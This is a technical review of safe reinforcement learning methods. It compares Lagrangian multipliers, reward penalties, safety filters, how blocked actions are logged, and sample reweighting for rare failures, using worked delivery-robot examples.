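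### Learning the multiplier

To avoid choosing λ by hand, most algorithms adjust it during training. They start from the Lagrangian, which adds the weighted distance from the limit to the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ[J_c(π) − d]

The policy update tries to raise L and the multiplier update tries to lower it. For a given λ, the term λd is a constant, so the policy is maximising the penalised return. Differentiating L with respect to λ gives the multiplier update, as ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows:

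λ ← max{0, λ + η[Ĵ_c − d]}

Here η is the multiplier's step size and Ĵ_c is the estimated cost of the current policy.

Suppose the robot starts at λ = 0 with d = 0.01 and η = 100, and that its estimates are exact. While it goes fast, its cost is 0.01 over the limit and λ rises by 1 per update. The robot therefore falls at twice the permitted rate for 96 updates before it switches to slow. Its cost is then 0.009 under the limit, λ drops by 0.9 per update, and the robot soon switches back. Over a long run it goes fast 47% of the time, which is the right share, but at any moment its policy is either too dangerous or too cautious. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes this delay as a known weakness of methods that learn a multiplier.

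In the earlier robot example, halving the reward estimates moves the switching point from 95 to 48, but λ settles around the new point and the robot still goes fast 47% of the time. Halving the cost estimates makes going fast appear to meet the limit, so λ stays at zero. If λ were fixed at 200, the same cost error would do no harm, because slow would still have a higher penalised value than fast (7.892 against 7.8). Learning the multiplier makes the robot vulnerable to this error because λ's update depends on the gap between the cost estimate and d. A persistent error also enters λ at every update, so even a small one can accumulate.

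The effect of critic bias therefore depends on how the algorithm computes Ĵ_c. CSPO uses the average cost of fresh episodes, so a biased critic can distort the policy update but can't directly change λ. The off-policy method in the driving toolkit *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead averages the cost critic's predictions over states from the replay buffer. If that critic underestimates cost, λ is too low and each predicted accident also counts for too little. The average also includes states from the middle of past episodes, so it may differ from the expected cost from the start of a new one.

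Another option is to penalise only the excess over the limit, and maximise J_r − κ max{0, J_c − d}. With κ = 200 the robot now chooses the 47% mixture, since cost within the limit is not penalised and each further fast delivery adds more penalty than reward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* that a penalty of this form, applied in each state, gives the same solution as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. They cannot compute that multiplier and use κ = 5 in every task, with a second stage that corrects unsafe actions. Without such a correction, the delivery robot would go fast every time at κ = 5. The method also needs a separate cost estimate, and an estimate of half the true cost would again show no excess.

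### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

*Safety Modulation* uses the cost critic to scale the reward. It multiplies the reward by a weight very close to 1 − b^(x − d), where x is the running forecast of the whole episode's cost and d is the cost limit. With b = 3 and d = 25, the weight is 0.996 at a forecast of 20, 0.67 at 24, zero at 25 and −242 at 30. The agent keeps nearly its full reward until the forecast approaches the limit, and then the penalty grows very quickly.

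Scaling works as intended only when the reward is positive. If a fall earns zero reward, multiplication leaves it at zero, and a negative reward times a negative weight becomes a bonus. This could matter in Safety Gym, the paper's set of simulated navigation tasks, where moving away from the goal can earn a negative reward. The critic's training loss also includes a term, 0.1 × Q_c², meant to prevent overestimation. For the patrol robot, which has a constant cost of 0.001 per step, a table of values trained to convergence on this loss would predict 0.001/(1.1 − 0.99), or 0.009, instead of the true value of 0.1.

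Even so, across six tasks with a cost limit of 25 and three runs per task, the method kept costs close to the limit and earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a learned multiplier to the standard algorithm PPO. Removing the extra term from the critic's training made the results more variable but led to similar final rewards. The agent counts the actual cost so far and forecasts only the rest, which may reduce the harm from a low forecast.

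### Experiments that compare the approaches

Nangue Tasse and colleagues provide the strongest case for putting the penalty in the reward. They modified a Safety Gym task so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1, and ran each method ten times. TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, learned short, risky routes. So did TRPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which had separate cost limits of zero. Replacing the −1 with the learned Minmax penalty greatly reduced failures but also lowered the return somewhat. The task suits this method because a collision can happen only once per episode and the aim is to make it as unlikely as possible.

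Belouadah and colleagues tested the case where some cost is acceptable. They ran 12 algorithms on nine navigation and walking tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs each. IPO, a penalty method whose penalty rises steeply as the cost nears the limit, ended over the limit on eight tasks. EPO, a penalty method that learns how strongly to penalise violations, stayed within the limit on eight but earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on seven. PPO-Lagrangian ended over the limit on four.

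Their own method, CSPO, was within the limit on all nine. It keeps separate critics and a learned multiplier, but when the cost is over the limit it temporarily raises the multiplier to

λ + α × excess / (‖∇g‖² + ε)

where ∇g is the gradient of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters and ε is a small constant. The increase is large where cost responds weakly to changes in the policy, and small where a strong push would overshoot. It disappears once the policy is back within the limit. Setting α to zero gives PPO-Lagrangian, which makes that comparison the most informative one. On the PointGoal task CSPO earned 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, against 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. The authors did choose different values of α for walking and navigation.

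Learned multipliers have a further problem when the cost limit is zero, because cost is never negative and the update can therefore raise λ but never lower it. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) tests this setting on eight difficult Safety Gymnasium tasks, with 20 million steps and five runs per method. Its method has no multiplier. Each update combines the step that would most improve reward with the step that would most reduce cost, so that the combined step achieves, by a local estimate, at least 75% of the best available cost reduction. The Car Goal results are typical of the trade-off. "Safe reward" is the average return with every episode that contains a violation counted as zero.

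| Method | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 66% | 1.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 45% | 1.2 |
| P3O (penalty on the excess) | 52% | 0.36 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 75% | 0.23 |
| RCPO (the method of Tessler and colleagues) | 77% | 0.21 |
| CPO | 82% | −0.73 |

The safest methods barely did the task and still had violations in about one in five episodes. RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian performed almost equally, although RCPO was designed around a penalised reward. Their similarity is consistent with the algebra, but these experiments compare whole algorithms rather than changing only the number of critics.

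Kanwar and colleagues tested adding critics to their method, which normally uses Monte Carlo returns for both reward and cost. On the Point Button task, this raised the average reward from 1.9 to 5.0 and the average cost from 15 to 36. They suggest that the reward critic learned quickly from plentiful data, while the cost critic had only rare unsafe events to learn from and signalled danger weakly or late, so the updates favoured reward. Using critics made no clear difference to CPO. A separate cost critic makes it possible to compare danger with a limit, but it can make the agent less safe if it has seen too few unsafe steps.

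## Recording actions that a safety filter blocked

Unsafe steps become even rarer when a safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out. If the filter replaces a dangerous action with another, the harm never happens. The step then has one outcome but two actions, the one the agent proposed and the one the robot executed, and the designer has to decide which to record with the outcome.

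*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways that filters change actions. Action replacement swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action that may be quite different, such as a random safe action or the output of a backup controller. Action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal. Action masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. When the agent picks from a short list of actions, masking keeps the log unambiguous because the agent can propose only permitted actions, but it leaves no data about the actions it removed.

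### Four ways to store the step

Suppose a filter replaces "fast" with "slow" whenever the delivery robot proposes it. The robot proposes "fast", goes slow, arrives safely and earns a reward of 8. Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to record this. In the table, p is the penalty applied when the filter intervenes, and the last column gives the danger a cost critic would learn to assign to "fast" if the log keeps the observed cost unchanged.

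| Record | Name in the paper | What the log stores | Learned danger of fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | naive | fast, reward 8 | 0.001 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | adaption penalty | fast, reward 8 − p | 0.001 |
| Executed action | safe action | slow, reward 8 | no data |
| Both | both | fast, reward 8 − p; and slow, reward 8 | 0.001 |

The true danger of going fast is 0.02. The first record gives 0.001 because every "fast" delivery in the log was actually a slow one. In general, as the paper's appendix shows, the estimate for a blocked action is the average outcome of whatever replaces it. The figure of 0.001 is correct for a robot that asks to go fast while this filter is attached, but 20 times too low for one that does go fast. The reward critic has the same problem and values both actions at 7.992, so the robot has no reason to stop proposing fast. If an engineer later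 removes the filter, nothing the robot has learned will stop it from going fast.

A better filter makes the cost data less informative. Krasowski and colleagues study filters that are proven to block every action that would break the safety rule. If the cost is nonzero only when that rule is broken, every recorded cost is zero, and a cost critic trained on any of the four records will predict zero everywhere.

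Storing only the executed action gives the correct danger for the slow action but leaves the fast action without data. A table of values would keep its initial value for the fast action, and if that was zero, the fast action would look the safest. A neural network would output a guess based on other actions.

The penalty teaches the robot to prefer "slow". Unlike the penalties for real falls in the previous section, any positive p is enough, because a blocked "fast" no longer earns extra reward. But p is the same whether "fast" would have caused a fall 2% of the time, 90% of the time or never. Krasowski and colleagues note that a provably safe filter can reject safe actions, though it never accepts an unsafe one. The penalty therefore records only that the filter blocked the action. If the designer adds the penalty to the cost instead of subtracting it from the reward, the critic learns a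 danger of 0.001 + p, which matches 0.02 only if p happens to be 0.019.

### Filters that let some actions through

A filter that blocks the fast action only some of the time creates a different error. Suppose one route in ten has a wet floor, and going fast causes a fall with probability 0.11 on wet floors and 0.01 on dry ones, which averages to 0.02. The filter has a moisture sensor and blocks the fast action on wet floors, but the critic's input omits moisture. The executed-action record contains many fast deliveries, all on dry floors, so the critic learns a danger of 0.01. The proposed-action record gives about 0.009. Both estimates satisfy the earlier limit of d = 0.01, but the true danger of going fast is 0.02, which exceeds it.

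Both kinds of record can cause further problems if the cost critic is itself the filter. Suppose it blocks any action whose estimated danger exceeds 0.01, and starts with the correct estimate of 0.02 for fast. With proposed-action records and a step size of 0.1, each blocked delivery that ends safely multiplies the estimate by 0.9. After seven such deliveries the estimate is below 0.01, and the filter lets the robot go fast even though doing so is as dangerous as before. With executed-action records, the estimate for fast would stay at 0.02 for as long as the filter blocked it. That helps if the estimate is right, but a harmless action with a mistaken estimate of 0.02 would stay blocked forever.

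### How the records affect learning

Krasowski and colleagues compared the records on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane. They used five standard learning algorithms, TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, with ten random seeds each. The filter relied on a set of states from which some action can always keep the system safe despite bounded disturbances. Agents never broke the safety rules with the filter, but without it they still did so after training had converged.

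On the quadrotor, the penalty record gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Agents trained with it also earned a higher average reward than agents trained without a filter, and a constant penalty was enough. Of 13 earlier general-purpose methods in the paper's survey that replace or project actions, six used the penalty record, five recorded the plain proposal and two recorded the executed action.

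Averaged over the five algorithms, storing the executed action (alone or with the penalised proposal) worked better than storing the plain proposal when the filter projected actions, and worse when the filter replaced them with random safe ones. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a random replacement usually differs more from the proposal, so the agent's policy was less likely to have produced it. This harms PPO most because it is on-policy. One exception to the average was the version of PPO that picks from a fixed list of actions, tested on the pendulum. With projection and executed-action records, its average reward was −0.52 and the filter stepped in on 28% of steps, against −0.14 and no interventions with the penalty record.

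They recommend the penalty record where possible, and the executed action only for off-policy methods. They also warn that a constant penalty could fail on other tasks, for instance if the agent finds an unintended way to avoid it. The experiments measured reward and reliance on the filter, but did not test whether any critic could predict the danger of a blocked action. By the argument above, none of the four records would have allowed a critic to do so.

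### Action aliasing

Recording the plain proposal worked much worse with projection than with replacement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) attributes this kind of failure to "action aliasing", in which the filter turns many different proposals into the same executed action.

Suppose the robot can choose any speed up to 3 metres per second and the filter caps it at 1.5. Proposals of 1.6, 2 and 3 all result in a speed of 1.5, with the same next state, reward and cost, so a critic that learns from proposals should assign them the same value. Algorithms such as TD3 improve the policy by following the critic's slope, which is zero above 1.5. If the best speed is 1.2 and the policy proposes 2.5, the critic has no slope to move the policy towards 1.2. With several action dimensions, the critic loses its slope only in the direction perpendicular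 to the edge of the safe set. The policy can still learn to move along the edge, but it may never learn to propose actions inside the set.

A penalty can restore the slope, and the usual choice is w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With w = 1 and a speed cap of 1.5, proposals of 3, 2 and 1.6 get penalties of 2.25, 0.25 and 0.01, which pushes the policy to slow down. But distance can be a badly misleading measure of danger. Exceeding the cap by 1 in an empty hall gets 100 times the penalty of exceeding it by 0.1 at the top of a staircase, even though the hall may be much safer.

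The alternative is to treat the filter as part of the policy. The critic then learns only from executed actions, and the policy update accounts for how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both designs. Aliasing is still a problem in the second design, because raising the proposal from 2 to 2.1 leaves the executed speed at 1.5, so the calculated effect of the change is zero. They argue that this is worse than aliasing when the filter is part of the environment, because there an imperfect critic may leave some accidental slope in the flat region, while the zero in the second design comes from the filter itself and doesn't go away. Algorithms such as A2C make identical updates under both designs, because their critic estimates the value of states without using actions.

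### A separate critic for the filter's corrections

For the design with the filter inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues add a second network, which they call a penalty critic. It takes the proposed action u and learns the discounted total of present and future corrections. Its target is

w‖u − u_safe‖² + γQ_pen(s′, u′)

where u_safe is the executed action and u′ is the next proposal. This is the update for a cost critic with the size of the correction in place of the cost. The policy then tries to raise the value of the executed action and lower the predicted corrections. A simpler remedy penalises only the current correction, but it can only push a proposal to the edge of the safe set. The penalty critic also takes later corrections into account, and can therefore move the policy further inside.

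These methods were tested on four tasks: the pendulum, a quadrotor, a robot that has to steer around obstacles, and a building's battery and heat pump. Each method had seven training runs. The table gives average returns for TD3, with the average number of interventions in brackets. Both penalised versions use w = 2, the largest weight in the study.

| Task | Filter in environment | The same, with penalty | Filter in policy | The same, with penalty critic |
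|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0.01) | −45.5 (0) | −10.5 (4) | −7.5 (17) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −66.3 (200) | −44.3 (135) |
| Obstacles | −34.2 (84) | −48.1 (97) | −51.3 (82) | −42.0 (39) |
| Building | −16.1 (17) | −20.9 (0) | −26.5 (23) | −12.6 (12) |

The penalty critic improved on the plain filter-in-policy design in all four tasks, though that design was weak in three of them. It also had a higher return than the ordinary penalty in every task except the quadrotor, where the two were close. The designs that put the filter inside the policy, including this one, took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long to train.

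Fewer interventions did not always mean better behaviour. On the pendulum and the building, the ordinary penalty eliminated interventions but lowered the return. On the obstacle course, it lowered the return and also increased interventions. This was clearer with A2C, whose return fell from −19.5 without a penalty to −56.1 at w = 2, while interventions rose from 57 to 100. An obstacle always stands between the start and the goal in that task, so the best safe route runs close to the forbidden area. Smaller weights did less damage. The penalty critic reached a return of −31.0 there at w = 0.5, though penalising only the current correction did better, at −26.1.

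A penalty critic learns in the same way as a cost critic, but it predicts how much the filter will have to change the agent's actions. An overcautious filter makes this prediction large even where nothing could go wrong. An action just inside the safe set adds nothing to it, however narrow the margin.

### Critics trained on proposed or executed actions

Markgraf and colleagues found aliasing fairly mild when the filter was part of the environment. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found that aliasing could halt learning altogether. Their filter uses a Koopman model, which describes the state with extra variables so that a nearly linear formula can predict the next state. At each step, the filter makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the predicted state within the safety limits.

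On CartPole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, 4 of 10 runs never learned. Their returns stayed between 8 and 32, while the other runs reached about 136. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the possible proposals to a single action, and the critic's value varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. When Kushwaha and Biron subtracted a penalty for the squared correction, with a weight of 0.3, all four stalled runs reached returns of 134 to 137 without violations. With a weight of 1, one of the four recovered only partially.

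They also compared critics trained on proposed and executed actions, keeping the penalty in both cases. The results were the same on seven of eight tasks. On the version of CartPole where the cart has to follow a path, one of the five runs with an executed-action critic stalled at a return of 31 and broke a protected limit in 92% of its episodes. None of the five proposed-action runs stalled. One failure in five runs is weak evidence, but a plausible cause is that the critic learned from executed actions while the policy update used it to evaluate proposed ones. Whenever the filter intervened, the policy therefore relied on values that the critic had never trained on. The executed-action version was also about six times slower because it had to run the filter for every target action.

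Recording the executed action can work well if the policy update takes the filter into account. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) store and evaluate executed actions for a four-legged robot, and their policy update calculates exactly how the filter's output changes with the proposed action. When they instead assumed that the output moves one for one with the proposal, the success rate in an unfamiliar environment dropped from 61.4% to 6.2%. The critic's data still contained executed actions, so the choice of which action to record cannot explain the drop.

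Kushwaha and Biron also ran their trained policies with the filter switched off, which shows how much danger the filter had masked. On the CartPole balancing task, policies trained with the correction penalty were unsafe in 0% of episodes with the filter on and 29.5% with it off. On the path-following version, the rate rose from 0% to 15.3%. On the quadrotor tasks, it never exceeded 2.1%, even without the filter. A critic trained on filtered records could not have distinguished these cases, because all of them looked almost perfectly safe with the filter on.

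A filter covers only the rules its designer built into it, and the log remains informative about the others. On the three-dimensional quadrotor path-following task, Kushwaha and Biron's agent never broke a limit that the filter protected, but it broke some other limit on 12.6% of steps. The cost observed on those steps is real harm caused by the executed action. When they added a learned multiplier on the full cost, these violations fell to 0.0% of steps and the return fell from 213 to 204.

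### Asking about actions the critic never saw

When only executed actions are recorded, the critic has no data on blocked actions. A similar gap can arise even when nothing has been blocked. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a filter for a robot arm that works from camera images. A safety critic scores possible actions, and the filter looks for one that has an acceptable score and is close to the task policy's proposed action. The usual training method fills the replay buffer with actions from a cautious backup policy whose only objective is to avoid failure. In the paper's task of lifting an open bag of sweets without spilling any, such a policy might never grasp the bag. At run time, however, the critic has to score the task policy's actions, which it has "likely never encountered during training".

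Their remedy is to draw half of the training trajectories from the backup policy and half from a task policy. A learned model of the environment generates these trajectories, so collecting the extra data causes no real spills, but the critic then depends on how well the model predicts spills. To test the change, they had the arm lift the bag along a diagonal path that always caused a spill without a filter. With a critic trained only on the backup policy's data, the filter produced erratic movements and the bag still spilled in 20% of trials. Mixing the data gave smoother movements and fewer spills.

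If the log records only executed actions, the critic has no data on actions outside the safe set and must extrapolate when the filter needs it to judge whether an unsafe proposal is dangerous. If the filter projects unsafe proposals onto the safe set, the data also cluster at the set's boundary.

### When a person does the blocking

A person can take the filter's place, as in the classic experiment *Trial without Error* (2017), by William Saunders, Girish Sastry, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans. For about four hours, a person watched an agent learn to play Atari video games and blocked any action that would have led to a catastrophe, such as losing a life in a particular way. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action, so its own record was of the second kind. The researchers also used the person's decisions as labels to train a classifier, which later took over the blocking.

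Blocking the agent's actions prevented every catastrophe when the catastrophes were simple to recognise. An agent that was penalised but not blocked kept causing them because it forgot what it had learned earlier. With more complex catastrophes, the classifier prevented some but not all of them, and the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. The researchers also calculated that harder environments would need an unworkable amount of human labour.

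The classifier learns how likely a person is to block an action, not how likely the action is to cause harm. If a supervisor always stops the delivery robot from going fast, the classifier learns a blocking probability of 1, even though going fast leads to a fall only 2% of the time. A tired supervisor who misses half of the dangerous proposals would lower the blocking probability, but the risk of a fall would stay the same. Because the blocking label is stored separately from the cost, it doesn't alter the cost data.

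A designer can do the same with an automatic filter by logging the proposed action, the executed action, the filter's verdict and the observed cost separately. An engineer can then rebuild any of the four records, train the policy on one and the cost critic on another, and change the penalty without collecting new data. The engineer still can't learn from the log how dangerous an action is if the filter always blocked it. Measuring that requires letting the action go ahead, preferably in a simulator.

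## Discarding or reweighting the unsafe samples already collected

The delivery robot's log, recorded without a filter, contains 200 falls in 10,000 fast deliveries. This rate of 0.02 equals the true danger p. The log is now fixed, and an engineer has to decide which records the cost critic will train on and how much each one will count. Any other estimate of the danger must therefore come from these choices.

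If the engineer keeps every safe delivery but only a fraction k of the falls, the critic learns a danger of

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

| Falls kept | k | Learned danger of fast | Learned reward value of fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.02 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0101 | 9.90 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.0020 | 9.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With the earlier limit of d = 0.01, losing 102 of the 200 falls is enough to make going fast look acceptable. If the engineer discards the same fraction of falls from a log ten times as long, the estimate is just as wrong but looks more precise.

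Putting a penalty in the reward gives no protection either. At λ = 200, the values estimated from the full log are 5.8 for fast and 7.79 for slow. If the engineer discards half of each action's falls, the estimates become 7.88 and 7.90. This also removes half of the penalties, so the robot learns almost as if λ were 100.

Discarding multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by k. For a rare event, this shrinks the estimated probability by nearly the same factor, but with k = 0.5 a danger of 0.9 drops only to 0.82. The actions stay in the same order of danger if k is the same for all of them, but k might differ between actions. For example, if falling at speed usually destroys the robot's recorder, the log might contain every slow fall but only 8 of the 200 fast ones. The learned danger of going fast would then be 0.0008, below the 0.001 for going slow.

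### Deleting by outcome, state or action

An engineer may have good reasons to delete records, such as a faulty sensor. Deletion leaves the estimate unbiased if the choice of which records to delete depends only on the state and action, which were settled before the outcome. Suppose the engineer deletes 9,000 of the fast deliveries at random. The estimate is still 0.02 on average, but its typical error grows from 0.0014 to 0.0044. Deleting every fast delivery leaves no evidence about going fast, but doesn't affect the estimate for going slow.

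On longer routes, it is easy to select by outcome without noticing. Suppose a robot leaving a junction has a 10% chance of ending up on a wet ramp, where it falls with probability 0.25. If the other routes are safe, the danger at the junction is 0.025. An engineer who distrusts the ramp's sensors removes every episode that crossed it. The engineer chose these episodes by state, but reaching the ramp is an outcome of leaving the junction, so the estimated danger at the junction falls to zero.

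Deleting only the steps that start on the ramp is better. The remaining records still include the one departure in ten that leads there, so temporal-difference learning gives the junction a danger of 0.1 times the critic's value for the ramp. If the critic starts at zero, the junction's estimated danger is still zero. But the designer now knows that the ramp's value is missing and can set it to 1 as a precaution, which raises the junction's estimate to 0.1.

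### Balanced batches and importance weights

Engineers also do the opposite and oversample falls. If the critic trains on random batches of 100 fast deliveries, about 13% of the batches contain no falls. A batch of 50 falls and 50 safe deliveries gives the network a steadier signal, but the critic then learns a danger of 0.5.

Importance weights undo this. Each sample's weight is its true share of the data divided by its share of the batch, and it multiplies that sample's effect on the update. Falls get a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and safe deliveries get 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The weighted share of falls is then

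(50 × 0.04) / (50 × 0.04 + 50 × 1.96) = 2/100 = 0.02

The weights restore the correct rate but add no information. The critic still has only 200 distinct falls to learn from, however often it trains on each one, and the estimate still has a typical error of about 7% of its value.

The weights also have to match the data that the engineer balanced. Last year's mixed log of slow and fast deliveries had an overall fall rate of 0.0029, so if the engineer balances the whole log, the correct weights are 0.0058 and 1.9942. Using 0.04 and 1.96 instead would put the estimated danger of fast deliveries at 0.125. The table shows the estimates with no weights and with the correct ones. It includes a third action, "very fast", which the robot tried too rarely to affect the overall rate.

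| Action | True danger | Balanced, no weights | Balanced, correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.001 |
| Fast | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Very fast | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.2 |

Balancing this log multiplies all the odds by 0.9971/0.0029, or about 344, so another remedy is to train without weights and then divide the predicted odds by 344. In a logistic model, this means subtracting ln 344, or 5.84, from the constant term. Gary King and Langche Zeng discuss both corrections in their 2001 paper *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, which deals with events such as wars. They also warn that ordinary logistic regression can underestimate the probability of rare events even on an unaltered sample.

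Both corrections restore the base rate of the log. If a new policy visits different states or chooses different actions from the policy that produced the log, the engineer needs another set of weights to correct for the difference.

Bootstrapping can make an uncorrected batch much more misleading. The patrol robot's true cumulative cost was 0.1 at γ = 0.99. If half the steps in each batch have a contact, the average cost per sampled step is 0.5, and temporal-difference learning settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. This estimate is 500 times too high because every target contains another estimate with the same error. Weighting contact steps by 0.002 and the others by 1.998, to match the true rate of 0.001 contacts per step, brings the estimate back to 0.1.

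### When a ranking is enough

The unweighted critic in the table above still ranks the three actions correctly. That ranking is enough to pick the least dangerous action or to decide which recordings a person should review first. It can also be enough for a safety filter, if the designer chooses the filter's threshold afterwards by testing it on data with the natural share of falls.

Ranking actions by danger is not enough for the constrained problem, which also requires keeping danger below a limit. The unweighted estimate of danger exceeds a limit of 0.01 even for going slow, so a learned multiplier would keep rising whatever the robot did.

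A fixed multiplier doesn't solve this. Moving from fast to very fast actually adds about nine times as much danger as moving from slow to fast (0.18 against 0.019), but the unweighted critic estimates that it adds less than a fifth as much (0.11 against 0.62). A λ that correctly trades off slow against fast therefore penalises very fast far too little. The robot needs calibrated probabilities, where events predicted at 2% happen about 2% of the time, to weigh danger against reward or to add up the dangers of successive steps.

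### Prioritised replay

Balancing a batch requires a label for each sample. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, use the critic's own errors instead. Let δ_i be the temporal-difference error of transition i, which is the gap between its target and the current estimate. The probability of drawing that transition from the replay buffer is

P(i) = (|δ_i| + ε)^α / Σ_j (|δ_j| + ε)^α

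The small constant ε keeps every probability above zero, and α sets the strength of the preference, with α = 0 giving uniform sampling. Prioritised replay can greatly speed up learning when the important event is rare. In a toy task where only one transition in memory had a nonzero reward, it needed orders of magnitude fewer updates than uniform replay. It also beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

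Drawing surprising transitions more often changes the value that the critic converges to, as Schaul and colleagues point out, so they multiply each update by

w_i = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

where N is the number of stored transitions. With β = 1 the correction is complete. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) gives the same warning and the same remedy, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on these formulas for training language models.

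Schaul and colleagues start β well below 1 and raise it to 1 only at the end of training. Until then, they argue, the policy and the targets are changing anyway, and they suggest that a small bias does little harm.

For a rare danger the bias need not be small. Suppose the estimate for going fast is correct at 0.02. A fall then has an error of 0.98 and a safe delivery an error of −0.02. With α = 0.6, a setting used in the paper, each fall is about ten times as likely to be drawn as each safe delivery, and falls make up 17% of the draws. Without weights, the estimate q rises until the upward and downward updates cancel. If the priorities are always up to date, this happens when

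q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1 / (1 + α(1 − β)))

With no correction (β = 0), the estimate settles at 0.081, four times the true danger of 0.02. At the paper's starting value of β = 0.4 it would settle at 0.054, and at β = 1 it settles at the true value. A cost critic trained this way is likely to exaggerate rare dangers for much of its training. This makes it more cautious about rare dangers, but the bias pulls estimates towards 0.5 from both directions, so a true danger of 0.9 would come out as 0.80 without correction.

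Prioritising by error has two further weaknesses here. If falls are partly random, each one still has an error of 0.98 after the critic has learned the correct rate, so the critic keeps replaying falls it can no longer learn from. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that the error is a poor guide when rewards are noisy. The steps that lead up to a fall have the opposite problem. If the critic starts at zero, these steps have no error until the cost of the fall has spread back to them. The algorithm updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition, so one with a low error at first may not be replayed again for a long time.

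Yang and colleagues object that changing how often the agent replays its violations has limited effect when the buffer holds very few of them. Their own method trains a second policy to produce more violations.

### Separate buffers for safe and unsafe samples

A more direct way to keep rare failures in training is to store them separately. Schaul and colleagues describe an earlier method that put positive and negative rewards in separate buckets and replayed a fixed fraction from each. Ju and colleagues do something similar with the safe and unsafe buffers for their four-legged robot, drawing 20% of each batch from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one in their listed settings.

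Their reason is that falls become rarer as the policy improves, so a critic trained from a single buffer would train on more and more safe samples and forget earlier failures. They write that the unsafe buffer helps with "maintaining calibration". It does prevent the critic from drifting towards predicting that everything is safe, but the loss function has no term to correct for the fixed ratio. Its only sample weight is the discount on unsafe labels described earlier.

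If 2% of all states lead to a fall within the horizon, a state of exactly average risk would get a danger estimate of 0.80 without the discount. At a horizon of 25 steps, which worked best in the reported tests, the discount can reduce an unsafe sample's weight to 0.28, but the estimate would still be at least 0.53.

The meaning of the output also changes during training. Ignoring the discount, the fixed ratio multiplies the odds by 196 when 2% of states are unsafe, and by about 2,000 when 0.2% are. An output of 0.5 would therefore mean a true danger of about 0.5% early in training and 0.05% later. A filter with a fixed threshold would become stricter as the robot became safer. Recomputing the weights from the current share of unsafe states would prevent this while keeping the old failures in the batch.

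Ju and colleagues report error rates consistent with this. They compared their critic with a fall predictor modelled on an existing system called SafeFall, in simulations where random pushes disturbed the robot. On flat ground, their critic classified 8.0% of unsafe cases as safe, against 16.8% for the other predictor, but it raised false alarms in 7.4% of safe cases, against 1.6%. It also gave warning about 30 steps before a failure, against 12. The sampling ratio can't explain all of these differences, because their critic also averages the more pessimistic members of an ensemble of networks. The reported overall accuracy of 62% is also inconsistent with error rates this low, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two predictors than for judging either one.

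### Forgetting old dangers

Unsafe samples can disappear even if no one deliberately deletes them, because most replay buffers have a fixed size and drop their oldest entries. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how an agent that learns to avoid a catastrophe stops producing examples of it and eventually trains on a buffer that contains none. Its value estimates for the dangerous states then drift until it tries the dangerous behaviour again. A large penalty doesn't prevent this, because the buffer drops the penalty along with the sample.

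An unlimited buffer only slows the process. If the delivery robot follows its 10,000 fast deliveries with a million slow ones, the 200 fast falls make up 0.02% of a uniform sample. A table of values would be unaffected, because updates for going slow don't change the entry for going fast. In a neural network the two estimates share parameters, so training on one can alter the other.

The remedy that Lipton and colleagues propose is a separate "fear model", F, that learns to recognise states shortly before a catastrophe. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius. The danger buffer never discards anything, which is affordable because catastrophes are rare. The model trains on batches drawn half from each buffer, with labels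 of 1 for danger and 0 for safe. Its output then lowers the target for the ordinary value estimate:

target = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ increases gradually to its full value during training. This method both reweights the unsafe samples and penalises the agent, so the penalty remains after the original accident has left the main replay buffer.

The paper describes F as a probability of imminent catastrophe, but the algorithm does not correct for the half-and-half batches, so a state of exactly average risk gets F = 0.5. If that average is 2%, the agent receives 25 times the penalty that a calibrated model would give it. Old labels can also become misleading, because a state enters the danger buffer when an earlier policy fails soon afterwards, and it stays there even if the current policy could recover from it.

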